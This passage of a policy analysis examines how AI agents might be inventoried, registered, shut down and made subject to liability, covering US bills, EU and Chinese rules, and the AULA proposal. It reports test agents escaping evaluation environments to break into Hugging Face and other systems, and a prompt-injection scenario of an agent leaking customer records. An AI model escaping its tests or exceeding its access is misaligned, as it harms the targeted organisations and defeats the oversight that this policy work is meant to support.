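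Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security has failed to meet even the government's minimal transparency standards. This doesn't necessarily contradict GAO, which checked whether the required information was there, not whether it let the public judge the risks. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including those on prohibited uses, so a use listed in the inventory doesn't necessarily have to follow the department's rules.

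GAO's latest review, from 14 October 2026, covers the Department of Defense. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts at that time. If those three people had reviewed every use themselves, they would have averaged 126 each.

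These inventories count uses, so a single entry could stand for thousands of agents that each run for a minute. More importantly, the agencies were legally required to list systems they had chosen and paid for, and some still missed tools from their own contractors. A list of agents run by outsiders, who may not want to appear on it, would probably be less complete.

### Drones that broadcast who they are

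Most drones that need to be registered in the United States must broadcast a signal called Remote ID. About once a second, the drone sends a serial number or temporary code, its position, height and speed, and the location of the person flying it, or its take-off point if it uses an add-on transmitter. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can match the number to a registered owner and share the name with police.

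Nobody can use the Remote ID signal to land a drone. Remote ID can prevent a flight only at takeoff, through a check that the manufacturer has to build in. A drone with built-in Remote ID must not take off if a self-test finds that the transmitter isn't working. Once the drone is in the air, the system depends on someone who receives the signal, knows what it means and can reach the pilot.

GAO examined whether police could play that role in *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024). It found that state and local police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation, and that the FAA had few resources to help them. The FAA was developing a way for police to look up registrations but had no plan or timeline for releasing it. An officer might therefore have a drone's serial number on a phone but no quick way to find out who registered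 it. The review looked at how the system was being put into use, so it doesn't show whether Remote ID has reduced dangerous flights.

Remote ID has advantages that agent IDs lack. People can see a drone, so one that sends no signal looks suspicious, whereas an unsigned visit to a website most likely comes from a person. An officer can usually walk over to the drone's pilot, while an agent's operator could be anywhere. A drone's manufacturer can build in a self-test, but a home-made script has no manufacturer to rely on. Agents are easier to deal with in one respect, because an agent making a purchase must send its request to a shop that can refuse it, while an officer at a stadium usually has no similar way to stop a drone.

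### What monitoring costs

A good list of agents can make an organisation careless. The retailer's board might approve wider access to payments after hearing that the company has found 76 of an estimated 100 agents, even though the gateway can block the actions of only 30. The Cloud Security Alliance found that many security staff were confident in their visibility yet kept discovering unknown agents, which suggests that this could easily happen.

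Employees may also hide their agents if they expect punishment, so stricter enforcement could make the list less complete. American aviation has addressed a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report their unintentional mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. The retailer could give employees a month to declare their agents without consequences, and have someone other than their managers collect the declarations. It would have to keep that promise even if it learned something alarming, though it could still cut off a dangerous agent's access.

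Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of what people used to do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. The analyst's agent might summarise sales reports and book a medical appointment on the same day, and one log would contain both. Such logs may also need to be kept for a long time, because some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running.

Drone law offers limited help here. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to Remote ID, partly because drone pilots generally can't expect the location of a flight in public airspace to be private. That reasoning applies poorly to an agent reading someone's email.

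Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records each party can see and how detailed those records are. A regulator might normally receive only totals, and get records with names only after showing a compelling need or persuading an independent adjudicator. The retailer could count connections to model providers by department, and open one person's records only after an incident. This would protect the analyst's privacy during the lunch hour, but the retailer would miss some misuse that only the details would reveal.

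The inventory itself is also worth stealing. Stein and colleagues warn that data about incidents and misuse could help malicious actors. An inventory of agents could help them more, because it might show which agent can pay suppliers, where to reach it, and that nobody currently owns it. CISA can publish its list of flaws fairly safely because attackers are already exploiting them and the list doesn't reveal which organisations still have them. An inventory does give that kind of detail, so the retailer should let most staff see only names and owners, and restrict addresses and permissions to the few people who need them.

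### Whether an inventory has to come first

Defenders of inventories reply that nobody can control what they don't know about. Directive 23-01 calls visibility "a basic pre-condition" for managing security risk, as quoted by the security company Tenable. This is true of many controls. An administrator can't choose to revoke a key without knowing it exists, and a two-week deadline has no effect on a server everyone has forgotten.

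In July 2026, DHS ordered civilian agencies to exclude and remove products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). Carrying out the order requires visibility, because an agency can't remove products it doesn't know it uses. But visibility alone would have left each agency to decide whether to remove them. CISA's directive 26-04, issued in June, combines visibility and control for computer security by requiring agencies to identify and tag their exposed systems and to fix the most dangerous flaws first (CISA, 2026).

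Some controls don't need an inventory. Limits on what any account can spend or export also apply to agents that nobody has listed. An organisation with a poor inventory can therefore set these limits now, and probably should, because its search for agents may never finish.

Nor does it follow that a better inventory is the best use of the next month's work. The retailer can revoke the company credentials of 50 of its 76 known agents. Suppose a new scanner would find 12 more. If they resembled the known ones, the retailer could revoke access for about eight of them:

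$$12 \times \frac{50}{76} \approx 8$$

The true number may be nearer zero, because agents that don't use company credentials are harder to find. In the same month, the retailer might be able to move 15 of the 26 known agents without company credentials onto accounts that it can revoke. Searching would still be better if a missing agent might be using the finance director's login, so the retailer could start by scanning the few laptops whose owners can move large sums of money.

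## Laws that would have agents listed, registered or labelled

US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI, but some still leave tools out. Lawmakers have proposed similar duties for companies and for the people who build or run agents. The effect of such a law on an agent whose operator doesn't take part would depend partly on who must comply, who would notice a breach, who could stop the agent, and what happens to an operator who ignores the law.

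Three of the measures are bills in the US Congress. The Stop Rogue AI Act covers agents inside an organisation's own systems, the AI AGENT Act covers agents that act for consumers on very large platforms, and the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act covers software that hides what it is. The European Union and China already have broader AI rules that apply to some agents.

| Measure | Who must comply | Who would notice a breach | Who could stop the agent | What an operator who ignores it risks |
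|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and their contractors | The organisation itself, or an agency checking its contractor | The organisation, on its own systems | Losing federal work; for most others, nothing |
| AI AGENT Act | Very large platforms, and providers of agents that use their special interfaces | Users, platforms, certifiers and the Federal Trade Commission | The platform, at the interface | Exclusion from the interface, and fines |
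| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Anyone who sends software to websites | The website, if it recognises the software | The website, or a court that can reach the operator | Up to $53,000 per violation |
| EU registration duty | Mainly developers of AI for listed high-risk uses | National authorities | The developer or deployer, if an authority orders it | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
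| EU disclosure duty | Developers of AI that deals directly with people | The person dealing with the AI, if they suspect it | The developer or deployer, if an authority orders it | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Chinese filing rules | Companies that offer certain AI services to the public | The internet regulator | The regulator, by suspending or blocking the service | Suspension or blocking |

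Members of Congress introduced several AI security bills after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The break-in helped prompt the Stop Rogue AI Act, but the AI AGENT Act was already in draft by then. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act is mainly a response to publishers' complaints about AI companies copying their articles.

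### A list of every agent on a network

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act would give the standards agency NIST a year to write standards for discovering, verifying and controlling agents. The standards would set out how an organisation can track every agent on its systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor agents as they run, and withdraw their access at any time, according to the press release *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* quotes the phrase "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" and reports that the standards should also cover tamper-proof logs.

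If an inventory is machine-readable, other software can use it. For example, a gateway could refuse any agent that isn't listed. But every discovery method misses some agents, so no organisation could prove that its inventory is complete. Instead of requiring a complete inventory, NIST could specify the searches, as CISA did when it told federal agencies to look for devices every seven days. Compliance would then be easier to check.

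Gottheimer's office wants organisations to verify an agent's origin, relying on "not just a vendor's word". A signed credential can prove which company vouches for an agent. The analyst's home-made script has no vendor or signature, so the retailer could learn little about its origin from checking credentials, though it could refuse the script because it is unsigned.

Tamper-proof logs would help investigators after an incident. In one common method, software gives each log entry a hash, a short fingerprint that it computes from the entry and the previous entry's hash:

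$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry and $H$ is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash can see that the log no longer matches it. The method can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and it doesn't record what the agent did where nobody was logging.

Axios reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations and that the bill would "push" federal contractors bidding for new work to meet them. Gottheimer's office instead says the bill "requires" contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. On either account, a retailer without federal contracts could ignore the standards. Even if the retailer had to follow them, the analyst would have no duty under them.

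Voluntary standards can still spread. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework began as voluntary guidance in 2014. Many companies adopted it, and a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it. If large customers started asking their suppliers about agent inventories, the retailer might need one for commercial reasons. Some of the bill's supporters would benefit from that demand. Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI agents. Infoblox sells software for managing the internet's domain name system, and it praised the bill for promoting discovery standards built on that system.

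Sources differ on when the sponsors introduced the bill. Gottheimer's office gives Wednesday 9 September. Nair, writing for the news site Forkast, gives 3 September, which fits Axios' report that the sponsors were introducing it on a Thursday. The bill does not appear to have advanced since.

### Registration in exchange for access

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would make the largest platforms accept their customers' agents, and make those agents' providers register. Warner published a draft on 29 June, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). This draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, which would presumably include Amazon but not the retailer. It would work roughly as follows:

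1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC may let providers register by attesting that they meet its terms.
2. A user authorises the agent to act on a platform, within stated limits.
3. The agent contacts the platform through an interface that the platform must maintain for outside agents. The platform can verify that the request is on the user's behalf.
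4. The FTC or an independent certification body evaluates the registration within 180 days of receiving it.

The draft doesn't specify whether an agent has to wait for that evaluation. If attesting is enough, a dishonest provider could have six months of access before anyone examined its claims. If agents have to wait, honest providers could be delayed by six months, even though Warner's office promises a process "swift enough to approve innovative user services". The workload could also be large, because people who run an agent only for themselves count as providers. If 100,000 of them registered at once, the FTC and the certifiers would have to evaluate about 560 registrations a day to finish within six months.

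Registered agents would owe their users duties of loyalty and care. An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. It can't use the user's data for advertising, or pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. No contract can waive these duties.

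A platform's own agent would also owe the consumer a duty of care, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*, which reports an analysis by Ellen Goodman of Rutgers University. Sellers pay Amazon to promote their products, so this duty could be awkward for Amazon if it wants its agents to recommend those products.

Users could notice some breaches, such as an agent buying the wrong shoes. They would be less likely to notice an agent slightly favouring shops that pay it a commission, because the pattern might be clear only across thousands of purchases. The FTC would have to assess compliance regularly and accept complaints, and certifiers would make periodic checks. No single agent provider or platform could supply most of a certifier's revenue, but several providers together could supply all of it.

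The FTC could deregister a provider that violates the duties, but it isn't clear how many violations this would take. One passage covers any provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, while another makes the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. Deregistration also wouldn't stop the agent from running. A platform could presumably refuse a deregistered provider's agent at the interface, although the draft lists only failure to register as grounds for refusal. The platform "may" refuse the agent but doesn't have to, and the agent could still use smaller websites.

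Platforms could also refuse agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, no longer have the user's consent, or fail the platform's security standards. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds would have to explain why to the provider and the FTC, and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The platform could keep the agent out during that time, and the provider could appeal to the FTC. This is close to the certified delegation that Zhang and Xu favour, because a platform could exclude unsafe agents but would have to justify doing so.

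The fines could be large because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum penalty per violation of this kind of rule was $53,088 in 2025, so a provider that misused 1,000 users' data could in theory owe about $53 million. A provider with no money or presence in the United States might never pay.

### Agents that don't use the new interface

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act does not address agents that control a user's browser and act on a platform as the user. The Act is written as if agents will enter through a separate "door", where the platform can apply rules meant for them. This is a serious gap, because Comet and similar agents already use the same pages as their users.

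The draft's wording supports the firm's reading. Providers must register before their agents use the special interface, so an agent that never uses it may not have to register at all. The loyalty duties apply to agents that act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A developer could argue that these duties don't cover an agent that hides inside a browser, and the argument would be stronger the less transparent the agent is. The FTC might reject this argument or write rules to prevent it.

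Developers would still have reasons to use the interface. A platform would have to document it and announce changes in advance, whereas a browser agent can fail whenever a shop moves a button. A registered agent would also be much harder for Amazon to exclude. But the developer would have to pay fees, keep records and give up advertising income from users' data, and would risk large fines. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling in Perplexity's favour also makes browser agents more attractive.

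Many established companies would probably use the interface, because they want stable access and have reputations to protect. It could improve how they treat their users. It would have less effect on agents whose developers prefer to stay hidden, unless platforms find a reliable way to recognise agents on their ordinary pages.

The interface also needs technology that companies don't yet share. The draft gives NIST 180 days to identify or develop standards for delegation, agent identity, immediate revocation and auditable records. That deadline looks optimistic, since NIST's existing project on agent identity began in February and has not yet produced its practice guide. Platforms would also have to give competitors full documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before the standards were due, so some might have to rebuild interfaces they had already documented.

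Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

### Penalties for agents that pose as people

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) deals more directly with browser agents. It defines a bot as software that accesses a website or other internet source, and includes AI agents among its examples. Under the sponsors' July text, a bot is a "stealth bot" if it doesn't disclose its identity and purpose beforehand, for example through an accurate user-agent string.

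The bill would ban using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation. It would also ban intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service.

These definitions are so broad that, read literally, they make an ordinary copy of Chrome a stealth bot, because it is software that accesses websites without disclosing why its user is visiting. Chrome's users would break the law only if they also burdened a site or disguised a bot as a person. But "commercial operation" is also broad, so Amazon could argue that an agent burdens its business by skipping adverts, even if the agent loads only three pages.

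The ban on disguise might not cover an agent inside a customer's browser. The browser sends its usual user-agent string, which correctly names the browser but doesn't mention the agent. A court would have to decide whether the developer intentionally concealed the agent or just left the string unchanged. Perplexity's refusal to adopt a string that Amazon could recognise would be better evidence of intent than the string itself.

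The bill does deal with the question of responsibility on which Perplexity won its appeal. The ban on burdening a site applies to anyone who deploys a stealth bot, directs one or causes its deployment, so a developer could be responsible even if the requests came from a customer's computer. It could also cover the customer who told the agent to buy shoes. The judges had worried about making such customers criminals under the anti-hacking law. This bill would impose civil penalties instead, but a shopper could still face a fine of $53,000.

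The FTC and state attorneys general could sue for breaches of the bill. Websites couldn't, although they would keep any claims under other laws, such as contract law. A shop that recognised a disguised agent could block it, but would have to persuade a public authority to enforce the bill.

A large penalty can make up for a small chance of punishment. If an operator gains $500 from each violation, the maximum penalty makes the misuse unprofitable once the chance of having to pay it is more than

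$$\frac{500}{53{,}000} \approx 0.94\%$$

or about 1 in 106. This might deter a company with an office and a bank account in the United States. An operator abroad who expects never to pay has much less to fear. In the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, supports the bill partly because technical tools can't stop "malicious foreign actors" that disguise their identity. Those are the operators that US courts would find hardest to reach.

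Opponents of such laws argue that anonymous crawling supports research and other public uses of the web. A reporter's simple price-comparison script wouldn't break the ban on disguise if it had no connection with generative AI, but a shop could still claim that the script burdened its business. A narrower bill could exempt research and journalism, or count only technical harm.

New York's legislature has passed a similar measure, the State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act*. Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the federal bill, H.R. 9915, on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

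None of the three federal bills has become law. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* called the possibility of Congress passing AI safety legislation before the November election perhaps "remote". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

### Registration and disclosure in the EU and China

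The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires both registration and disclosure. Article 49 requires developers to register certain high-risk AI systems in an EU database before putting them on the market or into use. The high-risk list includes systems for screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and marking exams. Public authorities that use such systems must also register, but private companies that buy them generally don't have to.

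Registration therefore depends on what an agent is for. If the retailer used an agent to screen job applicants, the vendor would have to register it, or the retailer would if it had built the agent itself. The retailer's purchasing agent and the customer's shopping agent would not have to be registered, however much money they could spend. Each database entry describes a system rather than each running copy, so a shop couldn't use the database to find out whose agent had just placed an order.

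Article 50 requires developers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that phones the retailer's customers would have to make clear that it is AI. An agent that fills in a form on the retailer's website deals only with a server, so the retailer probably has no right under Article 50 to know about it. Someone who downloads an open-source agent can also remove the notice, and its developer cannot restore it.

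The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. Article 50's duties began then, and Nair reported no enforcement action over agents' behaviour in the first five weeks, too short a period to show much. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. This effectively delays registration until then too, because the delayed rules define which systems count as high-risk.

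China's main filing rules for generative AI date from 2023 and apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. The rules don't cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so the retailer's purchasing agent would be exempt. A company offering a ready-made OpenClaw service to the public might have to file.

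If a service from abroad breaks the Chinese rules, the internet regulator can have other organisations take technical measures against it, such as blocking access. Since September 2025, app stores have also had to ask whether an app generates content with AI and check how it labels that content. Blocking and app-store checks have little effect on an agent that someone has already downloaded and runs with an open-weight model, because the agent needs neither a foreign service nor an app store.

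### Refusing every unregistered agent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a registration scheme called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which organisations would enforce by turning away unregistered agents. AULA would register each AI system as a legal object and tie it to at least one person or company that answers for it. Each registered agent would also carry contract terms and legal rules in a form that software can check when the agent acts.

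Blycha and colleagues argue that today's technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted its authority. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent orders 10,000 pairs of shoes by mistake. Its certificate can prove to the supplier which program placed the order, but not whether the retailer has to pay. An AULA entry would identify the responsible company, and if the attached terms set a lower limit on orders, the supplier's software could refuse this one before filling it.

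AULA would also have many organisations admit only registered agents, extending a similar rule that the six security agencies recommend for a single organisation's systems. Like Chan and colleagues' suggestion that services require identifiers, this rule does not require anyone to find unregistered agents first. As more organisations joined, operators who did not register their agents would lose access to more of the economy.

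Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among AULA's limits. They also leave open a formal account of the threats it must withstand and tests of whether it works in practice. They therefore argue for what the law needs, but do not show that the design would bring outsiders in.

A simple calculation shows when an operator would have a reason to register. Let $V$ be the operator's monthly gain from using outside services, $s$ the share of that gain from services that refuse unregistered agents, and $h$ the chance that the agent gets past a refusal by posing as a person. Let $c$ be the monthly cost of registering, including the risk of punishment once the operator is easier to identify. Registering pays if

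$$s(1-h)V > c$$

As an invented example, suppose $V$ is 100, an honest business faces a cost of 10, and a fraudster faces a cost of 60 because registration makes the fraudster easier to catch. The table shows how large $s$ would have to be.

| Chance of passing as a person | Honest business registers if refusals cover more than | Fraudster registers if refusals cover more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% of its gain | 60% of its gain |
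| 50% | 20% of its gain | Never |
| 80% | 50% of its gain | Never |

Where agents can easily pass as people, the operators who register are mostly those with little to hide. A fraudster might also register through a company with no assets, and the registry would then name an operator that couldn't pay damages.

The proposal looks most promising for dealings between companies' software. A supplier whose ordering system serves only other companies' programs can require a registered credential from every caller, so an agent gains nothing by posing as a person. An online shop can't require one without turning away its human customers.

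## Duties to shut agents down, and liability when nobody can

With a registry, a government can find out whom to contact about an agent, but the agent keeps running until somebody stops it. A shutdown duty requires a person or company to stop it. The duty can work only if there is someone to impose it on, they have a technical means of stopping the agent, and that means works on every running copy.

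If the agent's model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can usually do all of this, though perhaps not precisely. In June, Anthropic shut everyone out of two models, though the government had barred only foreign nationals, because the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

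The hardest part of shutting down a downloaded model is getting every copy deleted. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a government orders them all to delete it. If 99% obey, 100 people still have it, and any of them can make more copies. The government would also have to know who the 10,000 people are.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal for a shutdown duty is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency CISA, 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies.

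Each company would need to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system. Suspending one account could stop the analyst's agent without affecting anyone else. DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

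If DHS determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order the company to use these abilities. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or similar means. An appeal would not pause the order, and defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

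The bill applies to a company that "operates a covered technology or operates a system that incorporates such technology". These words presuppose an operator with control. The company must also offer the technology to others through an interface or hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing used to develop the technology must have cost more than $100 million at market prices. For a model that expensive, the bill's reach depends on where the model runs:

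| Where the agent's model runs | Whether DHS could order someone to stop it |
|---|---|
| On the servers of a company that earned $500 million from it last year | Yes, though scripts that the agent has left behind may keep running |
| On the servers of a smaller host | No |
| On the user's own hardware | No |
| Inside the developer's laboratory, before release | Probably not, because the developer doesn't yet offer it to anyone |

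An order could therefore reach agents that other people run if those agents depend on a large company's hosted model, but it could not reach downloaded copies. The bill mentions model weights (a model's parameters) in three places. When DHS updates the definitions, it must consider how companies make weights available. Companies must preserve weights after an order, and a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights counts as out of control. None of these passages requires anyone to recall or disable a copy.

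Lieu confirmed in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called a "difficult problem" because people can change them freely after downloading them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). His statement may slightly understate the bill's reach. The bill's definition depends on who hosts a model, not on whether its weights are public, so a cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model could have to shut down its own copy.

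The revenue test also leaves a gap for new models. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so the bill, read literally, would not require a shutdown capability for it until next January at the earliest. DHS could require one sooner by treating the model as the same technology as its predecessor or by changing the definition in one of its yearly updates.

A more serious gap is that the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Yet the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to that incident. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines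 red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Many of the incidents companies have disclosed could therefore fall outside the emergency power. Congress could fix this by extending the power to any test in which a model affects systems outside the test.

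The definition of an incident is otherwise broad. It covers any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody is harmed. If hostile text on a web page caused the marketing agent to send customer records to a stranger, that could qualify. DHS would have to respond proportionately, so it would presumably suspend one account rather than the whole model.

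The company must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. At the 20 actions a minute assumed earlier, an agent could take 432,000 actions in that time, so the duty depends heavily on the company acting before it reports. By late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

### Oversight duties in the EU, Singapore and the White House accord

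Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. These duties are part of the high-risk rules that the EU is postponing to December 2027.

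The Act defines a deployer as someone using an AI system "under its authority", which presupposes control. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the logs are on a vendor's servers, the deployer may have none to keep.

Unlike the American bill, the EU law can apply to someone running a downloaded model. Suppose a recruiter at the retailer secretly uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, whoever gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties. Here that would be the recruiter or the retailer, and an authority could order them to shut the agent down. But the authority would first have to learn about the agent, and the recruiter is unlikely to have built a stop button. The retailer's purchasing agent is exempt, as it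 is from registration.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, to limit the agents' tools and access at the planning stage. Because constant human oversight is impractical at scale, it recommends requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May added best practices and case studies, including some on third-party agents.

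The framework's advice on accountability begins "Once the 'green light' is given", so it suits the purchasing agent but not the analyst's agent, which nobody at the retailer approved. The framework also doesn't give anyone the power to order others to stop an agent.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, doesn't create a duty to shut agents down either. The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the document as saying the controls should ensure that "their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The word "their" presupposes that the companies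 control the models, but Meta and Nvidia have both released open-weight models and can't monitor what copies run by other people do.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it can apply to some incidents that the Kill Switch Act would leave out, but it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have since agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor might discover that a company can't reliably stop its own agents, but the accord provides no penalty if the company does nothing about it.

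### Making someone pay for what an agent did

If nobody can stop an agent, a court may still be able to make somebody pay for the harm it causes. People who expect to pay have a reason to prevent the harm, even without a regulator watching them.

Senator Josh Hawley argued for this approach at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, the day after the accord. He planned a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Hawley compared agents to other products and said that if one shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

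Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that existing law offers some remedies. State tort law lets people claim compensation for harm, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices. Criminal law is harder to use because hacking offences can require proof of intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human culprits in mind. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

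The liability standard determines what a victim must prove. Under strict liability, the victim must show that the agent caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Under negligence, the usual standard in tort, the victim must also show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Recklessness is even harder to prove, because it normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Hawley's bill would therefore help fewer victims than Ohm's proposal, unless it left their ordinary negligence claims in place.

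Under any of these standards, the victim needs evidence of what the agent did. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning they produce while working. That reasoning could help a court work out whether an agent followed its user's instructions.

Liability can also fall on someone who had no control over the agent. An employer is generally liable for harm its employees cause in the course of their work. If the analyst's unapproved agent sent customers' addresses to the wrong company while preparing a sales report, the customers might be able to sue the retailer. The retailer would have a strong reason to look for such agents, even though it couldn't have switched this one off.

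### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case is an early test of whether a developer is liable when its agent attacks a victim that nobody told it to attack.

OpenAI's public account of the incident could help either side. The company called the incident "unprecedented", which supports a defence that nobody could have foreseen it. But OpenAI also said that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". California can argue that a company that tells its agents to break into systems should expect them to try to break out of the test environment.

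OpenAI could answer that it has to remove a model's usual safeguards to measure how well the model can hack. That is a good reason for leaving the safeguards out of the model, but a much weaker one for letting the test environment connect, even indirectly, to the outside world. OpenAI might add that the agents got out through software flaws that nobody knew about. A court would then have to decide whether a careful company would have planned for unknown flaws. California seems to have the stronger argument on that point, since the purpose of the exercise was more or less to find such flaws.

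Whatever the outcome, OpenAI is an unusually convenient defendant because it identified its own agents as the attackers, has an office in California and can pay damages.

### Defendants who are missing, poor or abroad

Other operators may never pay, which also weakens their reason to be careful. Suppose an operator can take a precaution that costs $c$ and lowers the chance of an accident from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The accident would do harm $H$, the operator has assets $A$, and $f$ is the chance that the victim can find the operator and win in a court able to collect. An operator who cares only about money takes the precaution if

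$$c < f\,(p_0 - p_1)\,\min(H, A)$$

Suppose a precaution costs $20,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth taking.

| Operator | Expected saving from the precaution | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and will certainly have to | $50,000 | Yes |
| Can pay in full, with a 30% chance of having to | $15,000 | No |
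| Has $1 million and will certainly have to pay | $5,000 | No |
| Is abroad, where no court can collect | $0 | No |

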